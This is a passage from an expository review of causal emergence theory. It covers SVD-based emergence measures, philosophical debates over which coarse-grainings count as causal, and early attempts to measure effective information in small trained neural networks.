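*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) proposes a way to calculate the amount of emergence directly from the transition matrix, without searching for the best partition. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation whose running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of states, far more slowly than the number of partitions.

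### Singular values and reversibility

A transition matrix preserves some differences between starting points and erases others. In the four-state chain, starting in a rather than b makes no difference to the future, but starting in a rather than d makes a large difference. Singular values measure this effect. Any n × n matrix P has n mutually perpendicular input directions, each a weighted combination of states, that it sends to outputs that are also perpendicular. The *singular values*, σ₁ to σₙ in descending order, are the factors by which P stretches or shrinks vectors in these directions. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PPᵀ.

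The four-state chain has singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The matrix does not change the direction that weights a, b and c equally, or the direction of d by itself. It maps the other two directions, which are contrasts among a, b and c, to zero.

Zhang and colleagues connect these values to causation through reversibility. They call a chain *dynamically reversible* if its transition matrix has an inverse and that inverse is itself a transition matrix. Having an inverse is not enough. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has one, but it contains the entry −0.125, which cannot be a probability. Only a matrix that gives every state its own certain successor meets both conditions, and such a matrix also has the highest possible EI. (Physicists usually mean something weaker by a reversible chain, namely that its long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards.)

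Few systems are exactly reversible, so Zhang and colleagues measure how close a matrix comes to being reversible. Their *approximate dynamical reversibility*, Γ, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It equals n for a reversible matrix and is lower for any other. They also let each singular value be raised to a power α between 0 and 2 before summing. As α nears 0, Γ approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which reflects degeneracy, while α near 2 makes Γ more sensitive to determinism. All the figures here are for α = 1, the value they normally use.

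### The gain and the n-state chain

If some singular values are zero or nearly so, the system has more states than it uses to carry information forward. The proposed measure of emergence compares the average singular value with and without them:

gain = (average of the singular values above a threshold ε) − (average of all n singular values)

With a threshold of zero, Zhang and colleagues call a positive result "clear" emergence, and with a higher threshold they call it "vague".

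The n-state chain, with n − 1 shuffling states and one that stays put, has two singular values equal to 1 and n − 2 equal to 0. The first average is therefore 1, the second is 2/n, and the gain is 1 − 2/n.

| Number of states | Spectral gain | Gain in CP from grouping | Gain in EI from grouping (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.875 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

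The calculation uses no partition, but its result still depends on how finely the analyst divides the noisy region. Each extra noisy state adds a zero, which lowers the second average without changing the first. The analyst's choice of micro-states determines the transition matrix, and only once that matrix is fixed is the gain an intrinsic and objective property of the dynamics, as Zhang and colleagues describe it.

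The spectral gain also does not depend on how the states are distributed between the groups, and neither does CP. Eight states divided into two shuffling blocks of four have the same singular values as eight divided into blocks of seven and one, so the spectral gain is 0.75 for both, although grouping raises EI only in the uneven system.

### How closely the measure follows EI

Zhang and colleagues argue that EI rises and falls with the logarithm of Γ. They prove that, in bits, EI lies between log₂ Γ − log₂ n and 2 log₂ Γ. The lower bound is uninformative because Γ never exceeds n, so the bound is never above zero. They conjecture a tighter upper bound of log₂ Γ, which held in all their simulations.

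The simulations covered reversible and degenerate matrices with increasing amounts of noise added, and 100 random matrices of each size from 2 to 100 states. EI and Γ were positively correlated in all three families, but a system with a higher EI than another can still have a lower Γ. A four-state matrix used as an illustration in the paper has an EI of 0.77 bits and a Γ of 2.66, while the four-state chain has an EI of 0.81 bits and a Γ of 2.

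These simulations also compare EI and Γ for a single description. They do not test whether the spectral *gain* follows the gain in EI from grouping, and the evidence on that comes from a few worked systems.

| System | Singular values kept | Spectral gain | Actual rise in the average after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates (16 states) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Six AND gates (64 states) | 8 | 2.23 | 0.68 |
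| Network of 100 nodes in five communities | 5 | 0.56 | about 0.54 |

Both sets of gates come from Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, who had found causal emergence in them using EI. The spectral measure also shows emergence in these gates, and it matches the EI result for every other Boolean network that Zhang and colleagues took from the early papers. But researchers had chosen those networks to display emergence, so the match does not show that the measure can distinguish networks without it.

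The size of the gain is less reliable than its presence. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the largest improvement that an optimal grouping could achieve, but no grouping of the six AND gates could achieve 2.23, because the average singular value of a transition matrix cannot exceed 1 and the micro-description already averages 0.32. The figure is so high because m states that all lead with certainty to the same successor produce a singular value of √m. Averaging over only the eight values kept then gives 2.55, which is impossible for any macro-description.

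In the community network, two nodes are linked with probability 0.9 inside a community and 0.1 between communities. For networks built this way, grouping by community lowers EI from about 2.0 bits to 0.8 and raises CP only from about 0.30 to 0.34. The spectral gain of 0.56 therefore indicates substantial emergence where EI shows a loss and CP almost no change. Zhang and colleagues checked that the groups with the highest CP line up with the leading singular vectors, but they used simpler networks whose five communities were the easiest kind to find, with every possible internal link and no links between them.

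Their evidence from cellular automata is even weaker. They take one cell of an elementary automaton, fix its two neighbours, and write a two-by-two matrix for how the cell's own state affects its next state. If the two rows differ, the matrix is reversible and the gain is zero. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the gain is 0.71. The measure therefore indicates emergence exactly where the cell's own state has no effect. EI is zero there, and the only possible grouping, which merges the two states, leaves it at zero.

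The same thing happens in larger systems. If each of four states leads to all four with equal probability, the singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the gain is 0.75, which is higher than for the four-state chain. If all four lead with certainty to the same state, the gain is 1.5. EI and CP are zero for every partition of either system. A positive spectral gain is therefore not sufficient evidence of causal emergence on the older measures, even when the matrix is known exactly.

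### The threshold

Singular values computed from data are rarely exactly zero. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the matrix for the four noisy AND gates, the twelve zero singular values became small positive numbers. With a threshold of zero, the gain would have fallen to zero. They chose a threshold of 0.2, where the ranked values dropped clearly, and obtained a gain of 0.69, close to the 0.75 found without the added noise.

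A visible drop in the singular values is a sensible guide to setting the threshold. Without one, the analyst has considerable freedom, and raising the threshold can never lower the gain because the values are ranked. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state chain with singular values of 1.06, 0.80 and 0.35. Any threshold below 0.35 gives no emergence. They set it at 0.35, which removes the smallest value and gives a gain of 0.19. A threshold of 0.9 would have given 0.32. The best partition of the same chain increases EI by 0.02 bits.

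The effect can be abrupt, as in Hoel's system of two four-state blocks. As the probability p of staying in the same state increases from 0.25 to 1, two singular values remain at 1 and the other six, all equal to (4p − 1)/3, rise from 0 to 1.

| Probability of staying put | Gain in CP | Spectral gain, ε = 0.1 | Spectral gain, ε = 0.6 | Spectral gain, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
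| 0.625 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the gain drops from 0.68 at p = 0.32 to zero at p = 0.33. Hoel raises the same objection to low thresholds and describes the measure as mathematically unstable for such systems.

### Recovering the macro-states

Even a well-chosen threshold yields only a number of dimensions and a gain. It does not show which states belong together, because a singular vector gives every state a positive or negative weight instead of assigning it to a group. Discarding the small singular values does not produce a macro-description either. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that the reduced matrix may have negative entries and rows that do not sum to 1, so it need not be a transition matrix.

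Sometimes no suitable grouping exists. Suppose state a always stays in a, b always stays in b, and c moves to a or b with equal probability. Row c is the average of rows a and b, so one singular value is zero and the spectral gain is 0.37. But c is not interchangeable with a or b. Every grouping lowers EI, and the only lumpable one with more than one group, ab|c, lowers it to zero. Zhang and colleagues consider the spectral measure's sensitivity to this kind of redundancy an advantage over EI, which reflects only how similar the rows are. This sensitivity helps an analyst who is willing to leave c out of the model, since a and b alone have an EI of 1 bit, but not one who wants a partition.

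Zhang and colleagues add a clustering step to obtain macro-states. They describe each state's row by its coordinates along the leading singular vectors, then group the states using *k-means*, which sorts points into a given number of clusters around their averages. They set the number of groups to the number of singular values above the threshold. They then build the macro-matrix by summing the probability flow between groups, weighting each state by how often the system visits it in the long run.

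This step reintroduces the partition and the choices it requires. The threshold fixes the number of groups, and k-means can return different groups from different starting points. It also groups states with similar rows, although states with quite different rows can belong in the same lumpable group. In two of Hoel's Boolean networks, clustering found macro-descriptions with a higher EI than the published ones (1.91 bits against 1.84, and 3.17 against 3.00). Zhang and colleagues explain that they grouped joint states freely, whereas the original analyses grouped elements.

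They also state, incorrectly, that their macro-matrix agrees with the micro-dynamics for any grouping. If the first two states of their three-state chain form a group, the probability of remaining in that group is 0.9 from one state and 0.8 from the other, and a single macro-row cannot equal both. The proof fails because it inverts a matrix that is not square. Analysts who use the clustering step therefore need to test the resulting partition for lumpability, as they would any other.

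### Hoel's adaptation to CP

Hoel changes the measure in two ways to make it estimate the gain in CP. He discards the first singular value, since it is at least 1 in every transition matrix, however random. He then drops the threshold and takes the second singular value minus the average of all those after the first:

estimated gain = σ₂ − (σ₂ + … + σₙ)/(n − 1)

The estimate is correctly zero for the fully random system and for the one in which every state has the same successor, because all the remaining values are zero. In the two-block system, the estimate falls smoothly over the four stages in the table above, from 0.86 to 0.43, 0.17 and then 0. The value of 0.86 exactly equals the gain in a simpler version of CP, which replaces entropies with the probability of an effect given its cause and its improbability without that cause.

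The estimate still depends on the choice of micro-units. For the n-state chain it is 1 − 1/(n − 1), which gives 0.67, 0.86 and 0.93 for four, eight and sixteen states. It can also exceed the largest possible rise in CP, which is 1. If four of eight states always lead to one successor and the other four always lead to another, the estimate is 1.71.

Hoel also uses the spectrum to look for structure at intermediate scales, by counting every singular value after the first that exceeds the average. He tried this on his two eight-state systems that end in two groups of four. One value exceeded the average in the system with interchangeable members, by 0.61, and three did in the system with an odd state in each group, by 0.489, 0.06 and 0.06. The entropy of these contributions is 0 bits for the first system and 0.91 bits for the second, compared with 1.67 and 2.07 bits in his path-based analysis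 (the preprint's figures), so the two methods rank the systems in the same order but give different amounts. Hoel presents the spectral method as one promising proposal among possible others.

### Continuous systems

*SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to linear systems with a matrix A and Gaussian noise of covariance Σ. It uses the singular values of Σ⁻¹, which express how precisely the present state determines the next, and those of AᵀΣ⁻¹A, which express how precisely the present state can be inferred from the next. The measure is a quarter of the sum of the two sets' average logarithms. The gain is again the value for the dimensions kept minus the value for all dimensions.

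*An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* had already derived the maximum gain in EI per dimension by optimizing over projections. When the noise is equal in all directions and A is invertible, the spectral gain is exactly half of that maximum. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where one direction keeps 0.9 of its value and the other 0.1, the best projection gains 1.10 and the spectral gain is 0.55. For unequal noise the link is less certain, because the general proportionality that Liu and colleagues derive is exact only when AᵀΣ⁻¹A is the identity matrix, and in that case no EI can be gained.

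The first test by Liu and colleagues has two quantities that grow by 20 and 5 per cent per step, plus two variables that copy them. Two singular values of AᵀΣ⁻¹A are zero, and the gain is 0.4034. This figure depends on the units of measurement. Recording all four variables in units a tenth as large changes the gain to −0.17, although the system is the same. This happens because Liu and colleagues omit the zeros from the sum, since zero has no logarithm, but still divide by four.

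Small changes to A remove the zero singular values, and the gain without a threshold is then 0. With a threshold of 2, the gain is 0.4195. For a fixed number of dimensions, the value 0.4195 does not depend on the units. The threshold does, and in the smaller units every singular value would fall below 2. Liu and colleagues use thresholds of 2, 0.6 and 5 in their three tests, choosing each after inspecting the spectrum.

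The second test, an eight-dimensional random process, shows that the full theoretical gain may be unattainable here too. The least noisy directions were not all among those in which the next state best reveals the present one, so no projection could keep the best directions of both kinds. Liu and colleagues' projection achieved a gain of 0.4907, compared with the theoretical 0.5167.

For the third, they trained a neural network to predict a simulated epidemic from two noisy copies of the proportions of people susceptible and infected. They approximated the network by a linear system at each point and averaged the results. The spectrum had two large values, the gain was 0.87, and the leading singular vectors paired each variable with its copy, much as the encoder of Yang and colleagues had. This avoids training an encoder, but errors in the learned dynamics carry over into the spectrum. Liu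 and colleagues warn that the time step strongly influences the result for any process that runs in continuous time, because over a very short step almost every state leads to itself.

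## Theoretical arguments about which partitions should count

A high score does not settle whether a grouping should count as a causal description. Philosophers, computer scientists and the theory's own developers disagree about which groupings should count. Most of their disagreements can be illustrated with the four-state chain, in which a system in state a, b or c moves at random among those three states and a system in state d stays there.

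### Ambiguous macro-states

An experimenter can set a macro-state only by putting the system into one of the micro-states that belong to it. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that Hoel's 2017 version of the theory allows macro-states whose effects depend heavily on which micro-state the experimenter picks. Interventions on such macro-states are *ambiguous*.

Suppose an analyst groups a and d into a macro-state, ad, and leaves b and c alone. If an experimenter puts the system in ad by setting a, it will be in ad at the next step with probability 1/3, whereas setting d makes that probability 1. Hoel's averaging rule gives 2/3, which is correct only if the experimenter chooses between a and d with equal probability.

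*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a similar case in medicine. Total cholesterol consists mainly of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. A person can have a medium total with medium amounts of both, or with little HDL and a lot of LDL, and these combinations may affect the heart quite differently. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an ambiguous intervention.

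Averaging over an ambiguous macro-state is a problem because the cause itself varies. As one referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper pointed out, learning how someone carried out the intervention then gives information about its effects, which violates an assumption of causal modelling. A drug trial also averages over patients who respond differently, but this is harmless because they all receive the same treatment.

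The second objection is that grouping states and skipping time steps should *commute*, meaning that their order should not matter, but for ad it does. Two steps of the four-state chain have exactly the same transition probabilities as one, so taking two steps and then grouping gives a probability of 2/3 that a system starting in ad is in ad two steps later. Grouping first and then running the macro matrix for two steps gives 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Two laboratories that sampled the same system at different rates would disagree about it, and the error grows with time.

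| Steps after setting ad | Probability of being in ad, if set through a | If set through d | Macro matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

*Causal Emergence* traces both problems to the averaging steps in Hoel's definition and to its equal-probability distribution, which does not come from the system under study.

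Another referee argued, in partial defence, that grouping causes with opposite effects should lower the measured causal power, so a search for the highest score will avoid such groups. This holds for the four-state chain, where the partition ad|b|c has an EI of only 0.07 bits, but not in general. In the ten-state system from the discussion of search methods, the two noisy states have no effects in common, so a group containing both is as ambiguous as possible. Merging them still raises EI from 2.60 to 2.67 bits and CP from 0.78 to 0.84.

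### Requiring an exact macro-description

Neither objection applies if the partition is lumpable. In ab|c|d, for example, a and b each lead to the group ab with probability 2/3 and to c with probability 1/3, so it doesn't matter which of them the experimenter sets. The order of operations doesn't matter either, because if the macro matrix gives the right probabilities after one step from every micro-state, it begins the second step with the right probabilities, and so on.

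Of the chain's fifteen partitions, only the nine that put d with some but not all of the shuffling states fail.

Hoel made this a requirement in 2025, using the test that follows random walkers from every state for five steps. One step would be enough, because an inexact partition always shows a discrepancy after one step from at least one state. Starting from every state is important because a check of long-run frequencies alone would pass ad|b|c. In both the chain and the macro matrix, a walker that starts in a random state spends half its time in ad.

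The requirement also fixes what Hoel came to see as a defect in the original theory. Under that theory, a macro-description could replace the micro-description as the causally relevant one even when its groups were inexact, which he calls counterintuitive. He also suspects that large, structured systems may always have some macro-description with a CP near 1, especially if inexact ones are allowed. If so, an unrestricted search would find emergence in almost every such system.

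Jansma and Hoel nevertheless kept inexact partitions and reported, without showing the data, that checking consistency did not significantly alter their results. That may well be true of the small systems they built, but not of every system. In the ten-state example, the micro-description is the only partition finer than the one that merges the ninth and tenth states. Under their rule, the merged partition therefore keeps its full 0.06 rise in CP, whereas Hoel's test would discard that partition.

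An exact test has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a useful partition over a small difference between states. Suppose state a moves to d with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaves as before. Grouping a, b and c still raises EI from 0.80 to 0.98 bits, and CP from 0.40 to 0.98. But a now differs slightly from b and c, so the partition is no longer lumpable and fails Hoel's test. The best partition that passes is a|bc|d, with a CP of 0.56. Few matrices estimated from data would have any useful partition that passed.

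*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* offers a more practical version. It defines a *closure defect* as the largest discrepancy between the result of letting the system evolve before grouping its states and the result of grouping them first and then applying the macro-dynamics. The analyst accepts any partition whose defect is below a tolerance fixed in advance. Measured as the largest error in the probability of any group, the defect is 0.007 for abc|d in the leaky chain and 0.33 for ad|b|c in the original chain, so a tolerance of 0.01 accepts only the first.

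The analyst must also choose the tolerance, though this choice is visible. The tolerance only excludes bad descriptions, and a smaller defect does not make a description more informative. In the original chain, for example, abd|c has a smaller defect than ad|b|c (0.22) but an even lower EI.

### Where the macro-level probabilities come from

The best-known objection to the theory applies even to abc|d, so lumpability does not answer it. In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the effect comes entirely from normalization.

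His example has eight states. The first seven all lead to state 1, and the eighth stays where it is. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit when the first seven are grouped together. But the two figures describe different experiments, because equal probabilities for the eight states give the group of seven a probability of 7/8, while the macro calculation gives it 1/2. Aaronson would require the macro-level probabilities to be *inherited*, meaning added up from the micro-level ones. By the data processing inequality, the full micro-state would then always be at least as informative as the macro-state, because the first determines the second.

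In the four-state chain, the group abc inherits a probability of 3/4 and d keeps 1/4.

| Partition | EI, equal probabilities | EI, inherited | CP, equal probabilities | CP, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a\|b\|c\|d (micro) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ab\|c\|d | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| abc\|d | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ad\|b\|c | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gain in EI vanishes, and EI can then only test whether a grouping loses information. The groupings ab|c|d and abc|d lose none, and ad|b|c loses nine-tenths. CP still rises from 0.41 to 0.81, but only because the same 0.81 bits are divided by 2 for the four states and by 1 for the two groups.

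One of Hoel's arguments for the equal probabilities is that if the macro-level had to inherit its probabilities from the micro-level, nobody could assess a macro-level cause without first describing the micro-level. To judge how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one would have to weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. The n-state version of the chain supports this argument. With inherited probabilities, the EI of the two-group description falls from 0.81 bits with four states to 0.54 with eight and 0.34 with sixteen, even though the two groups behave exactly as before.

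However, neither rule removes the influence of the micro-units. Under Hoel's rule, the macro value stays at 1 bit and the gain depends on how finely the analyst has divided the noise, whereas under Aaronson's rule, the gain is always zero and the macro value depends on that division.

Hoel's 2017 paper also suggested that nature may act on a system with the probabilities that suit a macro-description. Aaronson replied in a post that unknown influences could also produce many other distributions. Hoel sent him a five-page response, but Aaronson said he stood by his post. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

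The first of Eberhardt and Lee's referees took a middle position that seems right to me as far as it goes—

equal probabilities suit the study of a mechanism in itself, but not the study of what a system actually does. They do not support the stronger claim that the macro-level carries information missing from the micro-level. An experimenter who works with the four micro-states is free to set d half the time, and then obtains the full bit.

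### Other measures and other distributions

If causal emergence depended entirely on equal probabilities, it should disappear when researchers change the distribution or the measure. *Consilience in Causation* tests this with three kinds of intervention distribution, each of which has known drawbacks.

The *observational* distribution weights states by how often the system visits them. It can hide obvious causes. If the elements in a ring copy one another and are all in the same state, nothing ever varies, so the measured causation is zero. Giving every state equal probability avoids this and, like randomization in an experiment, breaks the influence of common causes. Taken literally, though, it includes absurd alternatives. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England counts as just as much of a cause, because she also failed to water it. Comolatti and Hoel prefer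 a third option, *local* interventions, which consider only states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it in a single binary digit. They admit that this leaves open how close the states must be.

Comolatti and Hoel's main model has sixteen micro-states in two groups of eight. The system always jumps from one group to the other, so the macro-description is deterministic however noisy the individual transitions are. They varied the noise and the overlap between effects, and repeated the analysis with groups of unequal size and with a small network of noisy logic gates. Emergence appeared with all three distributions, and was strongest where the micro-level was noisy or degenerate. The one exception was system-wide effective information (EI) with the observational distribution. Comolatti and Hoel do not count this against the theory, because EI is then mutual information,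 which they say is not generally regarded as a measure of causation.

Under one of the measures they include, proposed by the philosopher Ellery Eells, emergence can still occur with inherited probabilities. The measure subtracts the probability of an effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. In the four-state chain, setting a leads to b with probability 1/3. Setting one of the other states at random leads to b with probability 2/9, because b and c lead to b as often as a does. State a therefore raises the probability of b by only 1/9. Averaged over all transitions, the micro-level score is 0.33. The two-group description scores 1 whatever the weights, because the only alternative to abc is d.

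This is better evidence than the rise in CP, because the gain does not come from dividing by a smaller number. It is still limited, because Comolatti and Hoel gave the system a perfect macro-description instead of searching for one. The test therefore shows that many measures favour a good partition once someone has supplied it. Because the groups in the main model are equal in size, equal probabilities for the sixteen states already give each group half, so system-wide EI cannot rise under that distribution either. It can rise only in the version with unequal groups.

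### Whether emergence depends on the observer

Even if a macro-partition shows a gain under every measure, the gain might reflect how we describe the world rather than the world itself. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that causal emergence is epistemic, meaning that a coarse description can be more useful for prediction and explanation but adds no causal powers.

Dewhurst's argument starts from the fact that micro-states fix macro-states. Any intervention on the macro-state abc is therefore also an intervention on one of the micro-states a, b or c. If the macro-level intervention really had more causal power, there should be a matching change at the micro-level, but there is none. The experimenter performs the same act and the system responds in the same way under either description. Dewhurst adds that Hoel's theory draws on an interventionist account of causation,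 which philosophers developed to explain how scientists use causal claims, not to say what causal powers exist.

Hoel replies that prediction and causation are different. The positions of all the particles in a room can, in principle, predict its thermostat reading. But Hoel points out that a reading of 20°C required the temperature, not that exact arrangement of particles, since countless others would have produced the same reading. The same is true of the four-state chain. If the system was in a and is now in b, it had to have been somewhere in abc but not specifically in a, because b or c could also have led there.

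That is a fact about the chain that does not depend on anyone's interests, and Dewhurst can accept it. The paper compares causal emergence with Daniel Dennett's *real patterns*, regularities that a higher-level description captures more efficiently than a state-by-state record. Some descriptions are objectively more efficient than others, even though no new power appears. Aaronson similarly holds that reductionists in general agree that he scratched his nose because it itched, and deny only that this poses any difficulty for physics. The remaining dispute is whether a better cause, in the sense of a more necessary and sufficient one, amounts to *more* causation, which cannot be settled by calculating EI or CP.

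A related worry is that the noise may exist only in the model. Perhaps a finer description that included whatever drives the shuffling would give every state a single successor that no other state shares. No grouping could then raise EI or CP. Hoel accepts this but thinks it has little bearing on science, whose models almost always leave something out. A model that left nothing out would have to cover the whole universe, and nobody could intervene on it from outside.

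*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* defines emergence relative to the analyst's choices. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it belongs to a class the analyst has declared admissible, does more than rename things, and improves a stated attribute, such as EI. Changing the coarse-graining or the attribute can change the result, but once both are fixed, the result does not depend on opinion.

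Choosing the map by optimization removes some of this freedom, since two analysts who maximize the same attribute over the same candidates will find the same highest value. They must still choose the attribute and the admissible maps. Several maps may share the highest value, and even the best map may not improve on the micro-description. In the four-state chain, for example, abc|d is the only partition with the highest EI when probabilities are equal. With inherited probabilities, it ties with the three partitions that merge two shuffling states, and none of the four beats the micro-description. If the states are those of two binary elements and d is 01, the rule for merging elements excludes abc|d.

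Descriptions may also rank differently on different attributes. The framework then allows a *partial order*, in which one description is better than another only if it improves at least one attribute and worsens none. If the attributes are EI and CP, grouping the states in Hoel's system of two four-state blocks is an improvement, because EI stays at 1 bit while CP rises. In a chain where two states move randomly between each other and two stay put, pairing the states raises CP but lowers EI, so neither description is better.

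Jansma and Hoel reject the view, defended by the biologist Denis Noble, that no level of causation is privileged. Most groupings of a computer's parts would average over bits of unrelated transistors and give a useless description, while a few, such as its machine code, make clear how it works. Noble's view cannot explain this difference. Jansma and Hoel find it equally hard to accept that only the micro-level causes anything, since the things studied by almost every science outside fundamental physics would then have no effects.

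The chain supports their first point. The partition ad|b|c is not a good description under either EI or CP, whether the probabilities are equal or inherited. Their method, which credits a partition with the amount by which it outscores every finer one, selects the same five partitions when the probabilities are inherited. Only the amounts change, with abc|d receiving 0.30 instead of 0.42. The difference between good and bad partitions can therefore be large and stable even if scores depend on the measure. It is less clear that their argument singles out *causal* levels, because a theory of efficient compression would also prefer machine code to random groups of transistors.

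### Other rules for choosing a partition

Some researchers ask which descriptions are self-contained instead of comparing levels. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use computer software as their model. Hoel describes this line of work as a search for macro-levels that are *causally closed*, meaning that the macro-level can be treated as its own cause without consulting the details beneath. Researchers studying causal abstraction similarly ask whether a high-level model reproduces the effects of interventions on a low-level one, and some have tested this in neural networks.

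Closure can show that a partition is a valid description, but showing that it is useful requires a further criterion. Putting all four states of the chain into one group, for example, gives a closed description in which the system never changes state. Hoel makes the same point with eight states that never change. Dividing them into two groups of four is exact but improves nothing.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) gives a rule for partitioning both causes and effects without a score. Two causes belong to the same class if setting either one gives every possible effect the same probability. Two effects belong to the same class if every intervention makes them equally likely. The result is the *fundamental causal partition*, the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information. The rule needs no intervention distribution because it compares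 the rows and columns of the transition matrix directly. Macro-interventions are never ambiguous, because every member of a class has the same effects.

In the four-state chain, rows a, b and c are identical, and so are the first three columns, so the rule selects abc|d for both causes and effects. The partitions for causes and effects differ in Aaronson's eight-state example. The first seven states form one class as causes because they all lead to state 1. As effects, state 1 forms its own class, and states 2 to 7 form another because they never occur.

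To test the method, Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons that responded to images. A horizontal bar made half the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The image did not affect the other neurons, which fell into a rhythm of their own half the time. From 10,000 images and responses, an algorithm recovered the four classes of images and the four classes of responses. Clustering the responses by similarity alone would have split each response class in two, according to whether the irrelevant rhythm was present. The example was deliberately simple, and the algorithm depends on the assumption that similar images have similar effects.

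The rule agrees with EI and CP on the basic chain, but not on slight variations of it.

| System | Highest EI, equal probabilities | Highest CP among lumpable partitions | Fundamental partition of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state chain | abc\|d | abc\|d | abc\|d |
| Same chain, a leaks into d with probability 0.01 | abc\|d | a\|bc\|d | a\|bc\|d |
| Two blocks of four | many tied, including the micro-description | the two blocks | the two blocks |

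The fundamental partition is also stricter than lumpability. In Hoel's eight-state chain, seven states never lead outside their set, and grouping them gives a lumpable two-group description with an EI of 1 bit. The fundamental partition keeps the seven apart because each has different effects within the set. This is too fine for someone who cares only whether the system stays in the set, but not for someone who might want to steer it within the set.

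Treating causes and effects separately also helps show where a gain comes from. In the four-state chain, grouping only the effects leaves EI at 0.81 bits. Grouping only the causes, and setting abc and d with equal probability, raises EI to 1 bit, which is the whole gain. If the grouped causes keep their inherited probabilities, EI stays at 0.81 bits, so the gain again comes from how often the experimenter sets d.

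Eells's measure behaves differently. With inherited probabilities and ungrouped effects, grouping the causes raises the average score from 0.33 to 0.50, because b and c no longer count as alternatives to a. Grouping the effects as well raises it to 1, partly because "somewhere in abc" is a less specific effect than "in b". The first increase is more persuasive because the scores before and after grouping are for the same effects under the same interventions.

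Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, also divide only the cause side, but into variables instead of states. They set all the source variables independently with equal probabilities, then subtract the EI of each part from the EI of the whole. The remainder is *synergy*, the influence that the parts have only in combination. If the chain's states are the joint states of two binary elements, each element alone has an EI of 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of synergy regardless of which joint state d is.

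This quantity resembles the practical criterion Psi, but it avoids subtracting shared information repeatedly, because independently set variables share none. Yang and colleagues prove that for discrete systems the synergy is never negative, and that dividing a part further can only increase it or leave it unchanged. The finest division therefore has the most synergy, so maximizing synergy would return the micro-units the analyst started with.

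## Measurements in trained neural networks with different units

A trained neural network has no agreed set of micro-units. Most current language models are *transformers*, which split a text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a block of neurons called the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes it, and both add their outputs to the residual stream. Some models replace the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The micro-units could be neurons, attention heads, experts, whole layers, directions in the residual stream, or features that a second network has learned to identify.

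Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a claim of emergence in a language model must describe the local mechanisms that produce its large-scale behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. Anyone who measures emergence inside a network therefore has to decide what counts as local, and researchers have made very different choices.

### Binned neurons and whole layers

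Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) made an early attempt to measure EI in trained networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. (The published version gives the first author's name as Marrow.) They treated neurons as parts and each pair of neighbouring layers as a system. They set all the neurons in one layer to independent random values, sorted every neuron's value into bins, and calculated the mutual information between the joint states of that layer and the next. This method includes every neuron but records only which bin its value falls in, and it does not account for which activations real inputs produce.

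The networks had to be very small. One classified iris flowers and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other classified handwritten digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To fit the digit task to this network, the researchers shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and used only five of the ten digits.

Mattsson and colleagues compared 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins for a single connection. As the connection's weight increases, EI rises to a peak and then falls. Using more bins raised the curve, as it does for a unit that copies its input, but did not change its shape. An analyst can therefore compare connections using a fixed number of bins, although the size of EI means little by itself. The test does not show that comparing neurons with groups of neurons would be equally reliable.

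Accurate estimates were difficult even at this scale. Mattsson and colleagues used ten million random samples and checked that EI had converged for layers up to six neurons wide. But the first layer of the digit network has 25 neurons, which gives about 34 million joint states even with only two bins per neuron. Few of those states would appear in the sample more than once or twice, and a state that appears only once seems to fully determine its successor. The EI estimate for that layer is therefore probably too high.

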